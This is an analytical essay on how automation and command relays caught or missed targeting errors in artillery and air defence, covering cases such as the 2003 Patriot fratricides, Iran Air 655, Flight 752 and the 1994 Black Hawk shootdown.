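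TACFIRE (the Tactical Fire Direction System), which the Army was testing by the mid-1970s, also automated the messages. *Voice Recognition Vocabulary for the Army's TACFIRE System* describes a network that receives target information, calculates the firing data and sends orders to the guns. An observer typed his request into a small digital message device, which prompted him for each item. The radio operator no longer had to write down the grid and nobody had to retype it, which removed two chances to garble it but also two people who might have recognised the place.

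In later HELBAT tests, the observer's laser sent its measurements straight to a computer, which calculated the settings and displayed them at the guns. Nobody spoke once a mission had begun, but the fire direction officer followed the target and the shell bursts on an automatic plotter and could step in at any time. The Army's summary of the tests up to 1979 gives these figures for stationary targets.

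| Method | Time to first round | Time to full fire on the target | Adjusting rounds | Error of the last adjusting round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 3 minutes | 14 minutes | 4 to 8 | 100 m |
| Hand-held laser | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes | 4 | 85 m |
| Laser on a tracking mount, with automatic data link | 1 minute | 2.4 minutes | 2 | 40 m |

The last method also had a steadier and more precise laser, so digital messaging explains only part of the improvement. The tests took place in easy conditions and assumed that a unit was available and already had approval to fire, so the times leave out much of a commander's decision. Firing two adjusting rounds instead of as many as eight also gives the observer fewer chances to notice a gross mistake before the whole battery fires, but it means fewer stray shells land around people near the target.

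The 1975 test shows how a faster message can contain less. The observer could send the battery computer the target's position but not a description of the target. If a message says "infantry in a wood", a person can check the map and see that the grid is in the middle of a lake, but a position alone doesn't allow this check. The Army regarded the missing description as a lack of realism and used message devices in the next test.

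Designers also lost a check on errors when they left out automatic plotting to save money. The HELBAT computer drew the target's path and the shell bursts on a plotter, but the first models of the Battery Computer System, which grew out of the HELBAT tests, did not. The Army mainly worried that this would slow the battery down, but it also meant that the officer had to read numbers instead of seeing on a plot that a shell had burst in the wrong place.

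AFATDS (Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System) began replacing TACFIRE in the 1990s and is still in use. It can compare a target with the boundaries, no-fire areas and unit positions in its database. This moves part of the fire direction officer's map check into software, which can repeat it for every mission without fatigue. The software is probably better than a person at detecting a grid 50 metres inside a no-fire area. But it cannot protect a unit whose position nobody has entered, such as a supply column that a radio operator might remember.

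Current links connect several headquarters. *Fires' Cell Transition to SBU-E* (Blazek and Cundiff, 2025) describes an exercise in which a battalion's fire support staff sent data by satellite to AFATDS at brigade, and from there to division. The brigade remains in the chain even if nobody there copies out the grid coordinates. Transmission now takes almost no time. In a live-fire exercise in Europe, an Apache helicopter sent a digital call for fire in less than a second, according to the U.S. Army's *Army aviation team achieves software success in live fire test*. At that speed, saving more time means shortening the human review.

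Pressure to shorten the conversation is older than these links. The U.S. Marine Corps' *FM 6-30*, a manual for observers, tells units to streamline the call for fire and limit radio traffic to essential, urgent messages. This makes sense because a delay can let the target escape and a busy channel can block another unit's call for help. But a plotter's remark that a village looks familiar may not seem essential.

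People who stop doing the work by hand may also lose the ability to check it. In the mid-1990s, *Fire Support Trends*, a collection of Army training observations, reported that battery leaders relied too much on an automated survey system and could not position their guns properly without it. By 2019, the Army's artillery school was again emphasizing manual charts, about a decade after it had begun to teach them less. *Field artillery back to emphasizing 'charts and darts'* (Sheftick, 2019) reports that the main reason was the threat of cyberattacks. Another reason, according to Chad Payne, an instructor at the school, was that soldiers who do not understand the chart do not really understand what the automated system is doing for them. A soldier who does understand it has some idea of what the answer should look like before it appears on the screen.

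Software designers can also reduce the load on operators. The U.S. Army's *AFATDS Gets an Upgrade* describes a redesign meant to reduce how much soldiers must remember to operate the program. Pam Savage-Knepshield, the engineer responsible for how people use it, said the change would let soldiers concentrate on their job instead of the "buttonology". Soldiers at Fort Drum, New York, tried the redesign in July 2024. Fewer menus may give operators more time to look at the target, although a unit could use that time to process more targets instead.

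### Tablets and shorter messages

Tablet applications have brought the same changes to smaller units. US Marines use one called KILSWITCH to build a "nine-line", the standard set of information for an air strike. One Marine told MilitarySpot that building the message can take as little as 30 seconds, while passing it by voice takes at least a minute or two, and that there was less chance of copying a wrong grid. The claim about errors is a user's judgement rather than a measured rate, but it is plausible because the application removes the copying. Users can still check the message by asking for a readback after sending it.

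Ukrainian gunners have used comparable applications, such as Kropyva and GIS Arta, since the fighting in Donbas in the 2010s. According to popular accounts, GIS Arta cut the time from a target report to artillery fire from about 20 minutes to one or two. The 20 minutes may include looking for a free battery and waiting for approval, so the difference doesn't measure how long relay staff took to pass on a message. The added speed could easily save lives, since a battery that finishes sooner can move before the enemy fires back. But these figures don't include how many wrong grids got through before and after the change, and a count of successful strikes can't show whether more or fewer shells land in the wrong place.

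### When a device fills in the missing value

On 5 December 2001, a US air controller near Kandahar, Afghanistan, wanted a B-52 to bomb Taliban fighters across a river. The aircraft dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb that exploded about 100 metres from American and Afghan forces. It killed three US soldiers and five Afghan fighters, according to the *Defense Department Report, December 5*.

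Defence officials later concluded that the controller had sent his own position. He had changed the batteries in his satellite positioning receiver, which then automatically showed its own location, and had not re-entered the target's coordinates. This account comes from the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai*. Dawn's *Karzai lucky to be alive* (2002) gives a similar version from the Washington Post, which cited a Pentagon source. Both rely on what officials told reporters, so they are weaker evidence than a published investigation, but they agree on the main point.

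The coordinates were hard to recognise as wrong because they had the right format and referred to a real place close to the battle. If the Taliban were a kilometre or two away, the first few digits may have matched those of the intended target. The bomb's guidance system could only take it to the coordinates it was given. To catch the mistake, someone needed the controller's position from another source, which a fire direction centre has if it has plotted its observer. With that information, software could compare the two positions as well as a person could, and probably faster.

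Pentagon officials blamed training. A controller who knows how the receiver behaves can check the screen after changing the battery, but he has to remember to do so under fire. If the receiver had restarted with an empty target field, he would have had to enter the coordinates again. Displaying the receiver's own location is useful when a soldier wants to know where he is, but dangerous when it appears where he expects the target's location.

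People often cite a second accident as an example of the same problem. In March 2002, howitzer crews training at Fort Drum fired two shells that landed about a mile and a half short, near a tent where soldiers were eating breakfast. Two soldiers died, according to AccessWDUN's *Second soldier dies after artillery shell accident near mess tent*. A widely repeated explanation is that nobody entered the target's altitude and AFATDS used zero. News reports from that week give no cause and identify no manual check that the crew skipped, so neither the default altitude nor a missed check should count as established.

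The explanation fits the direction of the error, because shells fall short when the target altitude is set too low, but it fits the distance less well. Fort Drum is roughly 200 metres above sea level. An altitude error of that size would bring a shell down a mile and a half early only if the shell were falling at about 5 degrees, and howitzer shells fired over several miles usually fall more steeply. If a missing altitude did play a part, it was probably not the only mistake.

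The soldiers were about 200 yards from the edge of the target area, according to The New York Times' *Army Training Accident Kills Soldier*. If they were outside it, a correct minimum elevation for the guns should have stopped the mission, whatever caused the wrong settings. In that case, either the minimum was wrong, the crew fired despite it, or the error came after the last check, as in Oklahoma.

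HELBAT is a better-documented case of a missing value. In the 1976 test, observers' laser readings of moving targets stayed in the message device until somebody pressed the transmit button. The message did not include the time of the reading, so the computer treated an old position as a current one. A vehicle moving at 20 km/h covers about 55 metres in ten seconds. For the 1979 test, engineers added the time to each message, and accuracy against moving targets returned to the level of the earlier, fully automatic system.

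In that test and in the account of the Kandahar strike, the equipment replaced missing information with a normal-looking value. A clerk may make the same mistake by guessing, but an empty box on a paper form gives the next person a reason to ask. Once a device has filled the box, later checks for missing entries or bad formatting will not catch the error. Limits on acceptable inputs could stop an altitude of zero in the mountains, but not an observer's own coordinates, which are a possible location for a target.

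## Air defence crews without the headquarters above them

Air defence crews depend on other people, many of them at a headquarters elsewhere, to tell them what the symbols on their screens are. A crew that loses contact with headquarters therefore loses information as well as a second opinion. An American crew in Kuwait in 2003 and an Iranian crew near Tehran in 2020 both lost contact, and each shot down an aircraft that its headquarters could probably have identified. But contact with headquarters does not always prevent such errors. Ten days after the Kuwait accident, an American headquarters that was in contact with its batteries gave an order that set off a fatal shot.

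### How a Patriot battery fires

The American crews operated Patriot, a missile system that protects troops and bases from aircraft and missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how an engagement runs. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist with the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with the system for more than 35 years, and the Army asked his laboratory to find out what went wrong in 2003.

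The radar detects an object, and the computer classifies it from the way it flies, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal. The crew add information from other sources, then decide whether the object is hostile and whether the rules of engagement let them shoot. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can still abort the missile in flight. The mode matters most when the crew are unsure, because hesitating prevents a launch in semi-automatic mode and allows one in automatic mode.

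Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. No friendly jets fly there, and a single missed warhead could destroy a city, so it made sense to leave almost everything to the computer. Patriot works lower down, in more crowded and confusing airspace. Hawley calls its rules for choosing targets "brittle", meaning they cope badly with unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to it against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle each step. Afterwards, the Army trusted the mode more than Hawley thought it deserved.

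According to The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional education, digital links to battalion headquarters let a battery's crew see which aircraft other units have identified as friendly or hostile, and lay the approved flight routes over their own radar picture. A battery may also need its battalion to send it current IFF codes, and the battalion's tactical director can order the battery to hold fire.

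The director's decision is a formal check. Passing on codes and radar tracks is relay work, but it supplies the second source of information needed to catch an error. Without it, no one can notice that a supposed missile is following the route home to an air base.

### The loss of Tornado ZG710

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado, the second of a pair returning from Iraq, was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF challenge, received no reply and fired. Both men in the Tornado, Kevin Main and David Williams, died instantly. The main public account is the Ministry of Defence's summary of an RAF Board of Inquiry's findings, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

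The battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had its own voice and data links. This relay could not give them a live air picture. To get a second opinion in the roughly one minute they had to decide, they would have had to describe the track to the neighbouring battery, wait for someone there to pass the question to the battalion, and receive the answer by the same route.

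The Board considered it likely that a better understanding of the wider picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. According to The Cove, the other Tornado's IFF was working, and ZG710 was following the published procedures for returning aircraft. An object that resembles a missile looks much less like one when it is flying home behind a known friendly jet.

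The crew's IFF challenge was a weaker check than it seems, because the computer already counted a missing IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile. When the crew sent their challenge and got no reply, they were largely repeating a test that had helped produce the wrong label. In the terms of Swain and Guttmann's handbook, the two checks had a high degree of dependence.

A second type of IFF might have helped. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code called Mode 4 and an unencrypted one called Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The Board thought the battery's isolation might have made the codes harder to obtain, and concluded that their absence made the accident more likely. It is hard to know how much more likely, because the Board's best explanation of why the Tornado did not respond was a power supply failure, which might also have disabled Mode 1. An IFF failure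 would not have removed the Tornado from the wider air picture, because other people could still know where it was.

The Board listed the battery's isolation as one of eight contributory factors. The right-hand column below is an inference from its findings, not something the Board assessed.

| Contributory factor | What went wrong | Would a full link to the battalion have helped? |
|---|---|---|
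| Missile classification | Criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them | It would not have changed the label, but could have given the crew a reason to doubt it |
| Rules of engagement | They were not robust enough to stop self-defence fire at a misclassified friendly aircraft | Only if someone intervened |
| Firing doctrine and training | The Army taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms | Only if the crew believed the battalion over the computer |
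| Isolated operation | The crew lacked the wider air picture | Yes, directly |
| Patriot IFF procedures | The battery had no Mode 1 codes | Probably, by making the codes easier to get |
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault that the aircrew did not know about | It would not have fixed the fault, but could have identified the aircraft another way |
| Routes and airspace control | Planners had not taken the Patriot batteries' positions into account | Not by itself |
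| Instructions to aircrew | Guidance on flying without IFF was misleading | No |

Several of these problems could have been fixed without involving a headquarters. The Board wanted much tighter classification criteria, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longtime critic of Patriot, asked how the computer could mistake a subsonic Tornado for a missile that flies at about twice the speed of sound. If a stricter speed limit in the criteria would have excluded the Tornado, software alone could have prevented the accident. The Board also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

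Postol's comments appeared in The Register's *Patriot missile*, where he also questioned the evidence about the IFF. He took the British findings to mean that the battery's data recorder had not been running. If so, the claim that the crew had properly challenged the Tornado rested largely on the crew's word. But the Board had access to the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, and it concluded that the IFF was faulty.

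That fault had already got past two checks. Ground crew tested Mode 4 before the engines started, and it worked. A British missile unit that regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft did not report ZG710 or log a fault. But the Board found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any challenge during its mission. The unit's silence could have meant that the IFF was working or that nobody had tested it. The head of RAF Strike Command later recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off, which would make silence count as a failure.

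### A second look that fired the missile

Other Patriot crews were getting false information from their screens. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter travelling with a Patriot unit, told CBS that operators saw ballistic missiles that did not exist, and friendly aircraft labelled as ballistic missiles. Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot battery's radar targeted an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the radar for an enemy's and fired a missile at the battery.

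Riggs also described a moment in a command post when everyone was staring intently at the screens and a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" In the passage that The Register quotes, Riggs does not explain what the technician knew or whether anyone was about to fire, so this is not a confirmed catch, though popular accounts can make it sound like one. If the technician did prevent a shot, it was an incidental check by someone who was not even a relay, and the next crew to see a false missile could not count on having a technician nearby.

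Commanders tried to build a more dependable check. According to Hawley, they wanted a "second look" before any battery fired, so they had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted the batteries to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. As the Patriot missile neared its target's expected position, its seeker switched on, found no ballistic missile and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. The missile killed the pilot, Nathan White.

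The director's order would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode, as the possible settings show.

| Battery mode | Launchers | What happens when the system reports a ballistic missile |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Standby | It cannot fire |
| Automatic | Ready | It fires unless someone stops it |
| Semi-automatic | Ready | It fires only if an operator authorises it |

The commanders had added a pause before the shot, but no step at the end of it for a person to decide whether to fire. While the batteries were in automatic mode, making a launcher ready was also the last authorization required for the computer to fire. A director therefore could not ready a launcher and decide later whether to use it.

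The effect of the order also depended on a setting at the batteries. The director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush, so the order could reach them word for word and still produce the opposite of what the director wanted. In the relay formula, this counts as an error the relay added, because the launchers could not have fired if the battalion had left them on standby.

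Hawley also doesn't mention any specific evidence that had to be checked during the second look. A rule could have told the director to compare the track with another radar's picture before making any launcher ready. That might have exposed the false missile, unless the interference affected both radars. Instead, the natural response to an approaching missile was to get the launchers ready, which removed the safeguard when the crews needed it.

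After the launch, the only remaining check was to abort the missile in flight. An Army board of inquiry found there had been enough evidence to do so and recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley called this conclusion hindsight bias and argued that the crews in both accidents had done what the Army trained them to do. The board may have been right about the evidence, but people with only a few seconds to notice it can easily miss it when they have learned to trust the system and think they have only told it to get ready.

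### What Hawley concluded about the crews

By Hawley's count, two of 11 Patriot engagements during the invasion hit friendly aircraft. He was not surprised, because in 1992 he had written a paper warning of the dangers of relying on automation in air defence. A senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that he had predicted everything that happened. Hawley therefore had a personal stake in blaming reliance on automation, but the Board of Inquiry independently criticised how the Army had trained crews to trust the system.

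He argues that automation changes an operator's job from controlling the system to watching it, which people do poorly over long periods. The general who asked for help after the accidents described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An operator who has only been watching must work out what is happening before he can judge whether the computer is right. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, makes this harder.

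After the 1991 war, the Army cut both the experience level of crews and their training. Before the 2003 invasion, training concentrated on rote drills. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even with somebody at the controls. If so, restoring a battery's link to its battalion would help less than the air picture alone suggests, because the crew would also need to know when to use the link to challenge the computer's label.

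The Army later added more oversight of decisions to fire. It also added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training had not become much longer, and that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. He gives no error rates, so his account doesn't show how much the changes helped.

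### Flight 752 and the lost call

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran was on alert for an American response after firing missiles at US forces in Iraq hours earlier. The crew were operating a Tor-M1, a mobile launcher with its own radar.

The crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign it with north. According to Janes (2020), this threw off the directions on their display by 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away from Tehran's main airport therefore seemed to be approaching from somewhere else. The crew could not detect the error from the aircraft's symbol alone, but anyone who compared their report with an accurate radar picture could have seen a large mismatch.

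The military had such a picture and had also cleared the flight. According to Iran's *Factual Report*, air traffic control sent the airliner's request to the Air Defense Coordination Center about 20 minutes before the shooting, and the centre approved it. FlightGlobal reported that the military had received the flight plan and that the centre was getting civil radar data. The airliner began its take-off at 6:11 a.m., and the first of two missiles left the launcher shortly before 6:15.

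The air defence operator who shot down UIA Flight 752 tried to report the target to the coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He classified the aircraft as a threat and fired without receiving a reply. OPSGROUP's *UIA Flight 752 Iran military shot down plane after chain of errors* quotes the rule from Iran's account that an operator who could not reach the centre and had no order to fire was "not authorised to fire".

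The American crew's rules in the Tornado case allowed them to fire in self-defence while isolated, whereas the Iranian rules required an isolated crew to hold fire. The Iranian rule was safer for airliners, but nothing in the launcher enforced it. A lock that opened only on a signal from headquarters could have enforced it, although it would also have left the crew unable to fire at a real attacker if the link failed.

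The lost call also doesn't fully explain the shootdown. In *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, a Canadian government team criticised Iran for concentrating on the operator and ignoring the people above him. The team argued that the launcher's immediate commanders should already have noticed such a large misalignment. Other airliners had left the airport earlier that morning, and if the crew reported them as the rules required, each one would have appeared in the wrong direction. The team thought such contacts were very likely.

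If the Canadians are right, the commanders above the launcher crew missed several chances to catch the error before losing contact with the crew. Perhaps the civil flight data never reached the people speaking to the crew. In *Command and Control Failures*, a chapter of their report, the Canadians note that Iran did not say where the launcher fitted into its coordination system. They had no access to the crew or the military's records, so their view of what the commanders missed is an inference. Iran had that access but was investigating its own armed forces.

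Software could have done part of this check without having to determine whether flight 752 was hostile. Airliners broadcast their positions, and a program that compared those broadcasts with the launcher's radar tracks could have warned of the misalignment as soon as one aircraft appeared in both.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On the morning of 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during the war with Iran. According to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the US command for the Middle East, "Kuwaiti air defenses" fired by mistake while Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

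In *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, the defence analyst Robbin Laird (2026) blames the shooting down of the three F-15Es on the lack of a shared air picture and argues that the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) would probably have prevented it. IBCS is an American network that combines data from many sensors into one picture and sends it to the launchers best placed to fire. The Tornado case makes the idea plausible. But Laird writes that Kuwaiti operators mistook the F-15Es for missiles on a cluttered radar picture and that the aircraft "were not hit". In fact, all three crashed, and the shots probably did not come from a ground battery.

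Newdick (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, examined video that appears to show a Kuwaiti F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E, and considered it probably genuine, though unconfirmed. An early press report attributed all three shootdowns to one F/A-18. Janes called this uncorroborated, but by May Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) stated it as fact. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, attributes the losses to friendly fire without naming who fired.

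If a pilot fired from close enough to see the F-15Es, a network for ground launchers would have helped only if its air picture reached him or the controller directing him. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that a ground controller might have guided the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft, but found even that barely plausible. Both types of aircraft carry IFF, and The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) treated why the pilot failed to identify the F-15Es as the most important open question. The site also noted in *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* that it was unclear whether the aircraft shared a data link.

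In late September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that the public information still did not fully explain the misidentification, so the incident can't yet count for or against the value of a headquarters. A later case shows that such mistakes can have causes other than separate national systems. Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that an American pilot ejected from an F-16 near the strait on 4 December 2026 because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CENTCOM's preliminary finding.

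### When waiting could kill the crew

Waiting for headquarters can get a crew killed. If the symbol on the Patriot screen in 2003 had been a real anti-radiation missile, the crew would have had about a minute to save themselves. Waiting too long can also kill the people a battery protects, because the battery may fail to intercept a missile aimed at them. In February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept a Scud because of a software fault rather than a wait for permission, and the missile killed 28 Americans in a barracks.

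After the F/A-18 accident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive before permission does. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never tested. The absence of further friendly-fire losses to Patriot in that war is also little evidence of whether the rule worked, because Patriot didn't fire again.

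How long a crew should wait depends partly on how many of the alarms are real. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 friendly flights pass a battery and its computer labels one in every thousand as an anti-radiation missile, producing ten false alarms. If the enemy fires one missile, ten of the 11 alarms are false, but if it fires 100, only ten of 110 are. A rule that suits a mass missile attack can therefore be reckless against an enemy with few such missiles. Postol said that the only anti-radiation missile in the area in 2003 was the HARM, an American weapon. If he was right, an alarm about an anti-radiation missile was very likely to be false.

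Much of what a battalion provides doesn't have to delay a shot. It can send IFF codes, flight routes and the positions of friendly aircraft before an alarm sounds. Only its second judgement on whether to fire takes extra time, and it can give that as a veto, so the crew can fire if no veto arrives in time. A veto would not work well over a slow voice relay like the one in Kuwait, but it could work over a direct link.

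The Cove recommends adjusting the rules of engagement for batteries that have no link to headquarters, and the Tornado case supports this. A complete ban on firing would be dangerous, however, because an enemy could disarm every battery by cutting its communications. Laird warns that enemies already look for command centres to destroy so that the remaining launchers are left uncoordinated. An army could instead let an isolated crew fire at ballistic missiles but require stronger evidence before it fires at anything that might be an aircraft. This would not have saved the F/A-18, because the computer had reported a ballistic missile. To catch that kind of error, the crew would need a quick way to check whether a second radar had also detected the missile.

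## What fully staffed chains caught and missed

The Patriot crew in Kuwait had no headquarters to consult, but crews and planners with plenty of colleagues have also hit the wrong target. Records of caught errors are harder to find, because investigators rarely write up a mistake that somebody stopped. The best-known exception involved a false missile warning in the Soviet Union.

### The missile warning that Petrov did not believe

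On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet satellite system for detecting American nuclear launches. The system reported five missiles. Three weeks earlier, the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner, and relations with Washington were tense. Petrov nevertheless judged the warning false and did not pass it on as a real attack. According to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, people credit him with preventing a mistaken retaliation.

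Petrov knew things the warning computer did not take into account. According to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, he had often heard in briefings that an American attack would be massive, so five missiles made little sense as an opening strike. He also distrusted the satellites. Ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles a few minutes later, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*.

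Petrov was also suspicious because the alert had passed through 30 layers of verification faster than he expected, according to Wikipedia's *Stanislav Petrov*. If all 30 layers tested data from the same satellite, their agreement was little better evidence than a single test. Sunlight on high clouds over North Dakota had caused the false alarm. Engineers later corrected the fault by comparing the warnings with data from a satellite in a different orbit, so a computer can now do part of Petrov's check.

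Petrov's sense of how a war would begin would be harder to program, and it could have been wrong. An attacker who wanted to kill the Soviet leadership first might have fired only a few missiles. Petrov called his decision partly an educated guess and said in 2013 that he had never been sure. He also thought his civilian training had helped, which suggests that another officer in his place might have decided differently. If he had believed the computer's warning, his superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate, so nobody knows whether a war would have followed.

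### A false altitude report on USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had the most advanced air defence radar at sea and a room full of people to interpret it, but it was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats at the time. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes comments by two senior commanders who reviewed the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry.

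The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. An operator on the Vincennes sent an IFF challenge and received a military code, probably because his equipment was still set to the area around the airfield and picked up an aircraft on the ground. He announced that the contact was an F-14 fighter. One officer suggested it might be an airliner, but nobody else questioned the identification.

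According to *The Fog of War*, a Navy history (Cox, 2018), the officer coordinating air defence had a sailor look for the flight in the published schedule. The flight was listed, but the sailor missed it, partly because the room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight had left 27 minutes late.

In the last half-minute or so before the captain, William Rogers, decided to fire, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. It was climbing, as the petty officer's own screen should have shown. The officer Rogers trusted to assess air threats passed the report to him as fact. That officer could have read the altitude from his own console, but later said he had "no reason to doubt" the men reporting it.

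Medical experts told the investigators that a man under stress, convinced that an F-14 was attacking, might have rejected any data that contradicted this. Cox gives another explanation. The ships shared radar tracks, and the computer had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a US Navy jet descending far away. Rogers asked about the old number and received an accurate answer about the Navy jet instead of the airliner. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, examines the same possibility. Both explanations may be partly right, since the mix-up could have started the belief and stress could have kept it going. Three other people in the room also thought the aircraft was descending, but the investigators could not tell whether they had reached that view independently.

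This case supports removing a relay, because the radar data were accurate and people introduced the error on the way to the captain. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended exploring a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen that Rogers was watching. But he also wanted to add a formal check, with an officer confirming important reports, particularly any that changed the tactical picture just before firing. Crowe, who had himself received bad information, first told the public that the airliner had been diving outside its air corridor, when it had been climbing inside it, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported.

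Correcting the altitude might not have saved the airliner. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last false report "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft would still have been unidentified, silent and heading for the ship, and Rogers had less than a minute to decide.

David Carlson, the captain of the frigate USS Sides, had the best chance of stopping the Vincennes from firing. He had pointed his missile radar at the aircraft, which would probably have made a fighter react. The aircraft did not react, and Carlson could see it climbing, so he concluded that it was an airliner. Although he had a radio and separate evidence, he kept this to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes's crew had better information.

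Another person listening to the same reports on the Vincennes would probably have believed them too. Assigning the existing crew better might have helped more. Rogers had moved his best air defence officer to a seat beside him, and an inexperienced officer was coordinating air defence. Crist thought this arrangement removed a double check on the reports.

### Two Black Hawks over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in clear weather over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The helicopters were carrying officials of the coalition that protected Iraq's Kurds. Controllers aboard an AWACS radar aircraft were responsible for tracking aircraft in the area. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by congressional investigators, and Leveson, Allen and Storey's *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using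 a Systems Model* describe how the controllers failed to catch the error.

The F-15 pilots had orders to search the no-fly zone before other coalition aircraft entered it. Nobody had told them that the helicopters were exempt. When the lead pilot reported a slow, low contact, an AWACS controller replied that he had no contact there. After a second call, a controller confirmed a contact but did not say it might be friendly. The pilot's IFF showed a friendly reply for about a second, then none.

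The lead pilot flew past the helicopters to identify them and mistook them for Iraqi Hinds, partly because their extra fuel tanks resembled weapons. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "tally two", which the lead pilot took as agreement, but the wingman later testified that he meant only that he saw two helicopters.

| Who | What could have exposed the error | What happened |
|---|---|---|
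| AWACS controller for aircraft in transit | The helicopters had reported their departure to the AWACS, and he had been tracking them | He confirmed a contact without warning that it might be friendly |
| Other AWACS controllers and their commander | Electronic information about friendly aircraft nearby | They gave no warning |
| Senior officer aboard the AWACS | Authority to stop the fighters | The pilots did not report to him as the rules required, and he did not step in |
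| F-15 wingman | He knew that he had not identified the helicopters | He did not say so, and fired when told to |
| Helicopter crews | They knew who they were | They could not hear the fighters, who were on another frequency |

Scott Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, wrote *Friendly Fire*, a book about the shootdown. Its contents list at the bookseller Schweitzer Online includes sections titled "When Everyone's Responsible No One Is" and "The Fallacy of Social Redundancy". The fallacy is to assume that having several people who could each catch an error makes a catch more likely, even though each may leave the job to somebody else. According to *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, when investigators asked the AWACS officers who was responsible for tracking the helicopters, one did not know and another answered, "No one is responsible."

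This is worse than the dependence in Swain and Guttmann's formula, where extra checkers may add nothing but do no harm. Suppose a controller who knows he is the only check catches 80% of errors, while four controllers who count on one another catch 30% each. Even if the four miss errors independently, 24% of errors get past all of them, compared with 20% for the controller working alone.

Snook also describes "practical drift", which Princeton University Press defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". The rule about reporting to the senior officer on the AWACS is a likely example, because a representative of the Air Force's accident board told GAO that such reports "may not have been common practice".

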